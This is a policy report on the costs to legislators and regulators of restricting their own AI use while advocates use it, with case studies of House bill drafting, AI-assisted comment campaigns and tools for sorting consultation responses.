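# What it costs overseers to work without AI when advocates and developers use it

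## AI-free rules and the argument against them

An AI-free rule is a rule or practice that keeps an overseer from using AI for some or all of its work. Overseers are the people and offices that draft, decide or enforce rules for others: legislators and their staff, the lawyers who draft bills, regulators, judges, and the people who write the values a company trains an AI system on. Some legislatures forbid certain AI products, some forbid certain tasks, and some lawmakers never use a chatbot.

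AI-free rules bind overseers but not advocates (anyone who tries to shape an overseer's decision) or developers (companies that build AI systems), who can use whatever AI they can pay for. Critics argue that this leaves overseers slower, less informed and more dependent on what others tell them. Defenders reply that judging is a person's job, and that people are more likely to do the judging themselves if they work without AI.

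### Who makes a rule, and where AI comes in

In Britain, Parliamentary Counsel, a team of specialist lawyers in the Cabinet Office, write the government's bills, and departments write most secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under an act. The Public Bill Office of the House of Commons helps individual members with their own bills and amendments, as Smith (2026) explained to a fellow MP in *Legislative Drafting*. In the US Congress, members' aides and committee staff prepare most of the material, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turns proposals into statutory language. Bodies such as the Congressional Research Service give advice.

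Overseers also use text written by outsiders. South Dakota state legislators have long taken bill language from other states or from drafts that industry and interest groups pitch to them, according to News From The States. A free draft like this is an information subsidy, meaning research, analysis or text that saves the overseer work and carries the giver's framing. Framing means choosing how to define the problem, which options to consider and which facts count, before anyone judges an option. A developer can be a regulated party, an advocate and a supplier at the same time. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Google's role in writing state bills on chatbot safety and its push for loopholes in them. Google's Gemini is also one of the chatbots that Congress gives its staff.

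AI can enter at nearly every step. Reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published in August 2026. Staff use chatbots to sort constituent mail, write speeches and draft amendments. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defense bill. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing. Sorting mail is mostly clerical, but choosing witnesses determines whose facts the committee hears, so a tool that suggests them helps frame the issue.

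### The forms an AI-free rule takes

Neither chamber of Congress bans every AI tool for every task. But Aubrey Wilson, managing director of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, that some members have banned AI completely in their own offices.

Other rules forbid only certain tools. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off the built-in writing and virtual assistants on the tablets it issues to members, because some of these features send data to cloud services. Third-party apps kept working much as before, according to Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*.

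A ban can also apply only to certain steps in the work. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to streamline their work but not to produce final products such as floor speeches, and the office runs unannounced spot checks. Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, circulated a more detailed scheme among party colleagues in June 2026. According to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026), the scheme would bar AI from voting positions, parliamentary speeches and published opinion pieces, and allow it for summaries, policy ideas and counterarguments. The line is hard to draw even in writing, because the draft restricts AI in parliamentary questions and letters to constituents but lets it "assist" in drafting both. Andrews wrote the policy with the help of AI. Schemes like this come close to staged use, which allows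 AI at some steps of a task and bars it at others.

Some overseers avoid AI without a rule requiring it. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles much technology law. Their staff may still use it. Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI, but Fields's press secretary uses it for research and saves three or four hours a week. When AI produces a briefing or submission, it indirectly influences the overseer who reads it, even if that overseer never uses AI.

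Some offices work without AI at certain steps, though they have never announced a ban. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts Australia's federal bills, published a statement of its AI uses and last reviewed it in May. The statement lists administrative tasks, routine internal messages, analysing information, and summarising or improving internal work products. It does not mention or forbid using AI to draft bills. Slow approval has a similar effect. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told a House subcommittee that authorising a new tool often takes more than a year and that some requests never get a formal answer.

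### The reasons for them

Defenders of these rules give at least five different reasons, which public debate tends to treat as one. The most concrete is confidentiality. Davies (2026), in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, reported to other parliaments' officials that the UK Parliament paused the full rollout of Microsoft's Copilot after trials showed that the tool might expose privileged material to the wrong reader by following old document-sharing links. A related reason is security, because an outside service, or software with broad access to a network, gives an attacker another way in.

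Accuracy matters more in statutes than in most writing. *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, from Kansas News Service, reports that Altaf Uddin, the Kansas Legislature's chief information technology officer, opposes AI drafting of bill text for now because one added or missing "not" can change what a bill means. Errors also take up other people's time. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case that the European Parliament's secretary-general recounted in November 2026. An AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. Those two days are a checking burden, the time an overseer needs to verify and correct text that someone else produced.

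Accountability means that a known person must answer for the result. The British government lets drafters use AI, most commonly to check and critique drafts, but a lead human drafter remains responsible for each draft, according to its answer in *Cabinet Office*, Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary questions.

The last reason is independence of judgment. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democratic state representative in Kansas, chooses to read testimony "with my own eyes" and work out for herself what a bill does. Senator Tim Kaine reads about AI and trusts his own judgment more than AI's. Andrews's draft policy treats speaking in parliament and deciding on legislation as essential elements of democracy that a member should not hand over to AI.

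Only this last reason is a claim about judgment. Better engineering can address the worries about secrecy, security and error. The European Parliament is building a platform on its own systems for sensitive work, and a more accurate model needs less checking. Having a named signatory partly addresses accountability. These measures don't address the worry that overseers who think with a machine will come to adopt its suggestions as their own views, and a more capable and convincing model might make that worse. Experiments on whether AI shifts its users' opinions are therefore relevant to this reason and hardly at all to the other four. A legislature that blocks a tool to protect its data has not taken a position on judgment, and its rule may lapse as soon as a secure version is available.

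### Congress in 2026

The Senate's restrictions mostly serve to protect data. In 2023 its administrators allowed ChatGPT and two rival chatbots for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data only. An October 2025 framework set up one tier for non-sensitive material and a higher one for official Senate data. In March 2026 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT became the first tools cleared for the higher tier, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The memo announcing this suggested Copilot for drafting and editing documents, briefing material, research and analysis. Those tasks make up a good part of a Senate aide's work, so the chamber is far from AI-free.

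The Senate does withhold agents from its staff. These are systems that carry out a task or a whole workflow without a person at each step. An agent can monitor a regulatory docket, read dozens of sources and write a memo on them while its user is elsewhere. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, from September 2026, drew on an internal message from the sergeant at arms, who runs the chamber's cybersecurity. Staff get the three chat tools free. The sergeant at arms has authorised no agentic product, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and no platform may access Senate drives, email or shared folders on its own. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank on government institutions, told NPR that the security risk is real but not the best explanation for the delay. The sergeant at arms takes the blame if something goes wrong and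 so has a reason to say no.

The House allows more AI use than the Senate. Its staff may use Claude as well as the Senate's three tools, and in 2025 the chamber bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which were in use by the following August. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that a September 2024 policy generally lets House staff use AI for internal matters that involve no sensitive information or major decisions, but requires a manager's approval for letters to constituents or a member's talking points. The guidance in force in 2026 lets staff use AI to help write bills but not to finalise them, and also prohibits deepfakes, using AI for personnel decisions and entering constituents' data.

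It is unclear how widely the rules are followed. Most aides who spoke to The Washington Post did not know them, and nobody could name a case of punishment for breaking them. Senator Bernie Moreno has described an office AI "staffer" named Albert, but his office did not respond when NPR asked whether Albert complies with Senate rules. The difference between the House and Senate is also easy to overstate. In the spring of 2026, Wilson wrote in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, that no parliament, including the House, had formally approved agents for internal use.

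Legislatures abroad vary as well. The UK Parliament has been cautious about Copilot but has piloted four agents. One searched the files of its research service, with promising results. An agent built to sort an MP's inbox never went live because it was too expensive and complex.

The European Parliament has tight restrictions on devices but hardly any on drafting with AI. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the Parliament's staff, use AI every day. By then, committee chairs were complaining about AI-drafted amendments, a few of which cited laws that do not exist. Rules from 2024 require staff, but not members, to label work they did with AI. In November, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a debate with colleagues, but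 this was not yet a rule. The Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to bind members.

### The argument in four premises

Critics of AI-free rules seldom set out their case in full. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Advocates and developers gain speed, technical depth and drafting quality from AI.
2. Overseers would gain comparably if they used it.
3. The gap that opens when only one side uses AI makes overseers rely on other people's framings.
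4. Abstaining protects an overseer's judgment less than this reliance harms it.

Therefore abstaining is a net loss.

The first two premises are about different quantities. A capability cost is the speed, depth or quality an overseer gives up by not using AI. A capability gap is the difference in those respects between the overseer and the parties it deals with. Suppose a committee's staff and a trade group can each analyse ten amendments a week. The trade group adopts AI and reaches thirty, while the staff abstain and stay at ten. The staff's work is as good as it was, but the gap has grown from zero to twenty. If AI would have taken the staff to twenty-five, the capability cost of abstaining is fifteen amendments a week, and adoption would have closed most of the gap. If AI would have taken them only to twelve, because a lawyer must check every line, the capability cost is two, and the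 gap stays wide whatever they decide. Even if lobbyists have become much faster with AI, it doesn't follow that a legislature should adopt it too.

The relative loss also matters more when overseers have to respond to an opponent than in work such as checking a statute's cross-references, where a trade group's speed does not cause errors. For example, the two sides may be arguing over amendments against a deadline, or a regulator may have to answer a technical claim that took its opponent an hour to produce.

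*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a paper on the US federal government, makes the fullest case for worrying about the gap. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies lagged even further. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen, partly because a constant lag produces a growing gap when AI progress accelerates. If C(t) is what AI can do at time t, an organisation that runs d years behind has a gap of C(t) − C(t − d). If AI improves by a steady amount k each year, the gap stays at kd. If AI's capability doubles every year and the lag is one year, the gap is always half of the current level, so it also doubles every year. An overseer that doesn't use AI at all does worse than one that lags, because its gap grows even when progress is steady. The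 formula assumes that better models turn directly into better official work, which is premise 2 again and needs its own evidence.

Vaintrob argues that the gap may give political power to groups that use AI well, through profits or AI-assisted lobbying, and that a government without its own expertise becomes more dependent on its suppliers and easier for them to steer. Slow adoption now also makes a rushed adoption more likely later, during a crisis and with less testing. But Vaintrob also warns that hasty adoption could open government to subversion, put unsafe systems into service and weaken oversight of AI companies, and rejects a simple choice between faster and slower adoption. The paper supports premises 1 and 3 far more than it supports any particular rule.

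Part of Vaintrob's account is also out of date. Defense Department staff built more than 103,000 semi-autonomous agents within about five weeks in the spring of 2026, according to Wilson's newsletter. Counts like this are weak evidence of how well anyone uses the tools, but they suggest that Congress now trails both the companies and the executive branch it oversees. People familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that the House adopted AI quickly for this reason.

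Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) offers a legal argument for premise 2. It starts from a "capability-accountability trap". Capability is a government's power to process information, coordinate action and carry out solutions on the scale its problems demand. Accountability is democratic control and legal limits on arbitrary power. Caputo connects the two through scrutability, which is how readily outsiders can understand an official action and tell who is responsible for it. An agency needs experts to govern a complex technology, but the more expert its work becomes, the less courts, Congress and the public can follow it. American law responded with records, stated reasons and disclosure, but these accumulated until they too were hard to follow. For example, a recent revision changed one number, the federal limit on fine particles in the air, and took three years, 700,000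 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

Caputo thinks AI could make understanding easier by translating technical material, bringing out the assumptions behind a conclusion and letting a court or a committee question an enormous record with little effort. A remark by Justice John Paul Stevens during the Supreme Court's deliberations on *Chevron*, a case about emissions rules, shows what happens without such help: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." This illustrates premise 3, though Stevens deferred to a public agency and not to a company with something to sell. Caputo asks for testing, monitoring and legal safeguards first, and offers a design but no trial results.

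Wilson told the House subcommittee that Congress cannot oversee AI "from a position of institutional dependency" and asked for money for training and experiments, including $50,000 for the House's bill drafters. Adam Kovacevich goes further and argues that security is often a pretext for slowness, since large companies already use these tools with sensitive customer data. He runs Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by the technology industry, which sells the tools and must follow the resulting laws. That interest does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to want better evidence than the comparison with business, especially since the Senate committee in charge points out that the Constitution protects the Senate's data.

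Pallone answered through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Kovacevich replied that heroin has no benefits to preserve, and that a legislator who sees only harm will write a bill that is "all brakes and no steering wheel". They were arguing about whether people must use AI to understand it, a narrower question than whether an overseer can do its ordinary work on tax or housing without AI.

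Sawyer Clayton's objection addresses the four premises more directly. Legislatures already employ staff to write summaries and find data, so legislators who avoid chatbots need not rely on a lobbyist's memo. If those staff can keep up, premise 3 fails. They are unlikely to keep up in a chamber like the Kansas House, which voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026. Sawyer Clayton blames the leadership for that pace and grants that many colleagues use chatbots because they have no other choice. Legislative staff elsewhere are also turning to AI. *A State of the Art Welcome* cites surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which the share of staff using it rose from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025.

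A further difficulty with Premise 4 is that an overseer who adopts AI also comes to depend on it. Copilot's built-in filters block some political requests. In the House they block requests to criticise a party or a politician, and in Westminster they stopped an MP from using the tool to write a newsletter. Users can see when a request is blocked, and the MP can still write the newsletter by hand. It would be much harder to notice that a model had left one policy option out of a summary.

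## When submissions outgrow the staff who must read them

Speed should be the easiest of AI's supposed benefits for advocates to test, because public offices count the submissions they receive. The most direct evidence comes from two American cases. Lawyers who write bills for the House of Representatives are correcting drafts produced by chatbots, and an air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 emails through a company that sells AI-powered campaigning. The evidence in both cases is weaker than the headlines suggest, but still too strong for an overseer to ignore.

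### Why the cost moves to the reader

Sending a legislature a ten-page bill used to take days of writing or a lawyer's fee. That effort kept the number of bills down and gave the recipient some idea of how much the sender cared. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, argued in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that public participation depends on some friction, and that if AI cuts the effort to zero, a mayor can no longer tell what matters to the public.

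Checking a draft has not sped up as much as writing one. A chatbot produces ten pages in a minute or so, but a lawyer must still look up every citation, ask whom each definition leaves out and work out whether the text does what its sponsor wants. A wrong term is also harder to notice in a fluent sentence. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* mentions an extreme case from software security, which the outlet covered in August 2026. Somebody filed 55 vulnerability reports within days, and AI had invented 54 of them. The recipients could find the real one only by examining each report.

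An office can have more checking to do because more items arrive or because each item takes longer. A sorting tool or a cap on submissions helps with the number of items, but it doesn't reduce the time a lawyer needs to check one bad tax bill.

AI can also make some checking less work. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes an AI error-finder built by a member of the Estonian public. It flagged a flaw in gambling legislation that let online casinos avoid about €2 million of tax a month. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, has encouraged the parliament to consider using AI to catch such errors. The extra work therefore falls on staff mainly when they have no such tool, or when their tool misses the errors that matter.

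### AI-written bills in the House

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel was busy long before chatbots. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, its head told House appropriators in April 2025 that the office had prepared 30,494 separate bills in the previous two-year Congress. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in that time, so at least 65% of those the lawyers wrote were never introduced. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than eight years earlier. Members proposed more than 1,387 of them at one stage of a single annual defense bill.

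Congress has paid for more lawyers. The office had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 78 in 2025, along with 23 support staff. The Next Web reports the later figures from Burke's March 2026 testimony, which the witness list for the House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) dates to March 17. But the attorneys' average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1 between 2018 and April 2025, and the share with thirty years or more of service fell from 19% to 9%. Burke described a "training bottleneck" in which the people who know an area of law best must also teach newcomers, which takes hours they would otherwise spend drafting.

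Members' aides and outside groups now send this office text they wrote with ChatGPT or Claude, according to The Next Web's summary of an investigation by Politico's Owen Dahlkamp. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting told him that AI use was becoming routine in the House. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. House guidance bars AI from finalising a bill, so a person must do it, often one of Burke's attorneys.

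Charlotte Lee, of the government software company Granicus, told Politico that the members and interest groups who send drafts to those attorneys can write with AI, while the attorneys cannot use commercially available products. She called this "a complete incongruency." However, a group of the office's staff is evaluating Copilot, with the House's authorisation, to see whether it speeds up work such as legal research. The office also runs the Comparative Print Suite, a tool Lee helped design, which uses language processing to show how a bill would change the US Code. If the software cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error instead of a guess.

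The mistakes in AI drafts are small and hard to see. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The wrong choice changes who gets the money. A credit reduces the tax a person owes, while a deduction reduces taxable income and so is worth more to people in higher tax brackets. A grant can reach people who owe no tax. Definitions cause similar trouble. A bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. AI drafts also cite statutes incorrectly, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, likened to putting thousands of bugs into the legal system.

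The most quoted claim is that the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to draft the same bill from scratch. It comes from one anonymous person who has advised the office on technology, and the office has published no record of the hours spent. Burke declined to comment to Politico, but his March testimony supports a weaker claim, that text from outside entities, human or computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. He added that in the near term the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload." By his account, outside text was already slow to fix before AI wrote any of it, and he expects more of it. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had received a vote in either chamber. The known burden so far is on lawyers' time, and nobody has traced a defective statute to a chatbot.

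Repairing a draft can take a lawyer longer than starting over, probably because the lawyer can't tell from finished text which choices were deliberate. If an aide asks for help with childcare costs, the lawyer will ask questions, including whether the money should be a credit or a grant. If the aide instead sends twelve pages containing the word "credit", the lawyer has to find out whether the aide chose that word or never noticed it before changing anything. Asking the aide may not settle the matter. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply, so some of them know less about what their own bill should do.

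Congress had begun writing bill text before settling the policy well before 2022. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* contrasts the present with the era of Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period. Members could first settle a tax bill's substance in a "conceptual markup", a committee session without statutory language. Hussey then questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives before he and a colleague wrote the text. The tax-writing committee dropped purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s, and more proposals began to arrive from outside groups. Committee staff numbers also fell that decade. By this account, AI has made it much easier to write text first, but the practice is older. The post also suggests, more hopefully, that staff could recover some of Hussey's questioning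 by working back and forth with AI, if lawmakers could be persuaded to work that way.

### Two counts of the same requests

Politico's article cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, a figure Burke gave in 2025 that covers only the first 60 days of the Congress that opened that January. His March 2026 testimony covers the first 13 months, when requests rose by 5.7%. The middle row below comes from subtracting the shorter period from the longer one, assuming both counts define a request the same way.

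| Period | Previous Congress | Current Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Remainder of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

After the opening rush, members asked for slightly fewer bills than their predecessors had. The 72% figure shows that requests came early, perhaps because members had old bills ready to reintroduce or a new administration's agenda to move. AI is a poor explanation for that pattern because its use in Congress spread through 2025 and 2026, which should have raised requests in the later months, not the first two.

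The number of attorneys also grew faster than the number of requests. In 2025, 78 attorneys handled about 298 requests each over 13 months, down from about 323 each for the 68 attorneys who worked there in 2024. If they are still under more strain, it must be because each request takes longer, they spend more time training colleagues, or they have more work that this count omits. The 13-month figure is good evidence against a surge of new requests, but it doesn't show whether AI drafts are slow to fix.

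An independent study, Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, also found no surge in bills. Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the last two Congresses through Pangram, software that detects AI writing. It flagged about a quarter of the documents members submitted to the Record in the latest three months as AI-generated. Many documents submitted this way are tributes and commentary that nobody delivers aloud. The share for floor speeches was about 3%. After accounting for members' earlier productivity, Decker found that those who used AI did not introduce more bills.

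This was a first pass on a blog, and Decker later found an error in the method and withdrew a result about staff who change offices. The count is also a limited measure of the checking burden because it covers only introduced bills, and Burke's attorneys have often rewritten the text by then. Their office prepares nearly three bills for every one that members introduce, so much AI drafting could pass through it without affecting Decker's count.

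AI is only one reason the office needs more help. BPC Action, an advocacy group linked to the Bipartisan Policy Center, asked appropriators to give the drafters and committees more money, citing *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress now has a stronger reason to spell out what it delegates, and explicit text takes longer to write. This may account for some of the rise in work that people attribute to chatbots.

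### A worked example of the checking burden

No one has measured how many requests contain AI text or how much longer they take, so the numbers here are illustrative, apart from the 78 attorneys. Suppose 40% of requests contain AI text and each of these takes 50% longer than an ordinary request. The office's workload would then grow by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. Since 20% of 78 is 15.6, the office would need about 16 more attorneys to keep its old pace, even if the number of requests stayed the same.

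Sixteen more people would be a lot of hiring for an office that typically takes on four to six attorneys a year. In 2025 it was able to hire eleven partly because four of them had worked there before and needed no training. The office's 2026 budget request was $18.4 million, and staff account for 93% of its spending. That is roughly $170,000 per person, so sixteen more would cost at least $2.7 million a year.

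If a tool saved the attorneys 10% of their time on every task, the workload would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times the original, and the office would need about six extra attorneys instead of sixteen. To offset the added work completely, the tool would have to save one-sixth of their time, about 17%.

The result is less favourable if the tool helps only with AI drafts. These would make up 40% of requests but half of all working hours, because each takes 50% longer than other requests. If the tool saves 10% of the time spent on them, the office still needs eleven more attorneys. The tool would have to cut the time per AI draft by a third to bring total working hours back to their original level.

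The extra time per draft matters more than any other number here. If better models produced drafts that took only 10% longer than ordinary requests, the office would need three more attorneys. If AI drafts took 20% less time, it would have six more than it needed. A month of timesheets that separated AI drafts from others would settle much of the argument, but the office would first need to know which drafts came from AI. One staffer told Politico that using AI still feels taboo and people tend not to mention it.

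By restricting their own use of AI, the attorneys lose only what a tool would save them, here the difference between sixteen attorneys and six. The rest of the burden comes from other people's use of AI. Trials on legal drafting would be needed to show whether a tool would save 10% on that work.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The problem at the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, was the number of submissions. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have set sales targets and charged manufacturers, distributors and installers fees starting at $100 for a gas furnace and $50 for a gas water heater. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths and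 more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. The board rejected them 7 to 5 in June 2025.

Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most agenda items draw a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, who took credit for the campaign, is a public affairs consultant and a partner in a lobbying firm. The firm's clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

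CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's repeated requests for comment. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database, which he called gruelling work. Klink said the campaign had informed residents about the rules' costs and made it easy for them to write to the board. By their account, the emails came from real people whom the company had persuaded to take part.

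The agency's staff became suspicious after examining language patterns and metadata, and wrote to about 175 of the senders to check whether they had sent the messages, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had, and three said they had not.

Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, because no campaign should send an official a letter in the name of someone who knows nothing about it, but they are too few to show how often this happened. Even if the five people who answered had been a random sample, the true share of false letters could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not, and people who had never written to the agency may have been especially keen to say so or especially likely to ignore its email. The agency said it had too few answers to draw a definite conclusion.

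It is also unclear what AI did in the campaign. CiviClick's website offers AI help in writing custom letters. Staff can recognise 20,000 copies of a form letter as one campaign, but differently worded letters look as if they came from people writing independently. However, the agency did not establish that AI had written these emails, and a company could ghost-write letters in strangers' names without it.

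People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The federal prosecutor for the region had warned in the preceding weeks that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about the cost of converting their homes. The article names no board member whose vote the emails changed, so its evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* (Takemura, 2026) reports that environmental and health groups have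 asked state and local officials to investigate.

AI would not have helped the agency much here. A chatbot could have summarised 20,000 emails in an afternoon, and the summary would have shown overwhelming opposition. But the staff needed to find out who had sent the emails, and they could not have done that just by reading them faster.

### Sorting responses with Consult

Reading speed is the main obstacle when submissions are genuine but too numerous. British officials faced this in 2025, when an independent review of the water industry drew more than 50,000 responses. They used Consult, a tool the government built for its own staff as part of a suite called Humphrey. Consult groups responses by theme so officials can see which arguments people made and how common each was.

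According to government figures reported by Stokel-Walker, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, or roughly half a penny per response. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the output. If an official needed three minutes to read and classify each response, an assumption made here only for scale, the same job would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. The government, which built Consult, projects that the tool could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year if departments used it widely.

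The 22 hours of checking work out at about a second and a half per response. Nobody can read a submission that fast, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample of responses. That is a sensible way to find out whether the categories are broadly right, but a poor way to find the single response from an engineer who has noticed that a proposal will not work, because a sorting tool may file it under "concerns about cost" with thousands of others. The choice of themes also frames the consultation for ministers, who will mostly see it through them. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check that the themes and the sentiment are accurate, and that officials should declare when and how they used AI.

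Legislatures have begun to sort amendments in a similar way. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar proposals, find overlaps and flag possible filibusters, so that its staff can compare the substance more quickly. A clerk can check a grouping fairly easily by reading two of its amendments side by side. It is much harder to confirm that a tax bill uses the right kind of subsidy. This suggests that AI is likely to reduce the work of checking when its output is easy to verify, but may only move that work elsewhere when it isn't.

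### Answering volume without AI

Overseers can also deal with volume by changing what they accept. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggested to Stokel-Walker that the obvious way to stop flooding is to let every citizen say one thing. A cap like this costs little and needs no AI, but it would not have stopped the South Coast campaign if the 20,000 emails carried 20,000 different names. It would also have to apply across proceedings, because Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets a person object to housing projects once and then sends the objection to every project under review.

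A cap therefore needs some way of checking identity. The South Coast agency is considering human verification for all submissions, and planners suggest lighter measures, such as asking for a postcode or asking what stake the person has in the decision. These checks also burden honest participants. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, warned that fear of data leaks can keep people from commenting. Online comments became common during the pandemic partly because they allowed shift workers, carers and disabled people who could not attend a meeting to take part, and a demanding identity check could exclude some of them again. Even Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the gas rules, expects new safeguards to discourage participation.

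Ignoring AI comments altogether is the hardest option to apply. Cabaldon's bill, introduced in the California Senate in February 2026, would let public agencies disregard such comments and would specify that a "member of the public" does not include an AI system. Agencies would still have to recognise AI comments and decide how to treat residents who asked a chatbot to put their own opinions into better English.

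An agency can avoid part of the problem by giving less weight to how many submissions it receives. If 20,000 emails make the same four arguments, the staff have four arguments to answer, whoever wrote the emails. This works well for technical questions, such as whether a heat pump fits in an old house, but less well for an elected board that legitimately wants to know how many of its constituents are angry.

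None of these measures suits the House drafters, whose clients are the members themselves. Burke's office cannot easily tell a representative to send fewer bills, and it already knows who sent them. Instead, in 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and do not want legal review, which frees the attorneys for those who do. The track involves no AI and probably saves many hours. But it also allows a chatbot's draft to come back formatted as a House bill without any lawyer in the office having asked whether its tax credit should be a grant.

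## Whether AI improves legal and official drafting

How much the House drafters lose by not using AI depends on how well it does their kind of work. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of AI for drafting statutes, but researchers and governments have tested it on related work, including judgments, legal memos, court files, civil service briefings and summaries of bills. The results range from large gains to near-total failure, mostly depending on the task.

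### What a draft has to get right

A good bill cites the right provisions and uses each defined term in the same sense throughout. It also fits the law already in force and does what its sponsor wants. Suppose a bill raises the fine in section 12 of an older act. If the legislature has renumbered that section, the reference is wrong. If clause 2 defines "vehicle" to include bicycles, a speed limit for vehicles in clause 40 will also bind cyclists. And if another act already sets a fine for the same offence, a court will have to decide which fine applies.

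A careful reader can check a draft's references and definitions from the text alone, but checking its fit with existing law means searching the statute book. Checking whether the draft serves the sponsor's purpose is harder, because that purpose may not be written down. Software that searches and compares text should therefore help most with references, definitions and fit with existing law, and should help with the sponsor's purpose only if someone describes that purpose to it.

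Fluency is a poor guide to the quality of AI legal drafting. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how several models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners praised the models' style and language, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions in the written test, even though the models could search precedents and the human candidates worked from memory. Some cited statutes that do not exist or applied real ones to the wrong point.

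A more positive result comes from Romania, where bills carry a statement explaining their purpose. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026), six models wrote such statements for 15 legislative changes. The best three scored about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness in meaning to the official version, and the others scored between 3.75 and 4. However, another AI model gave the scores. Similarity to the official statement is a reasonable test of how well a model explains a bill, but it does not show whether the bill would work.

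### More cases from the same judges

The largest trial took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, it finds the ten best-matching passages in a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes and passes them to the model, which cites them in footnotes the judge can open.

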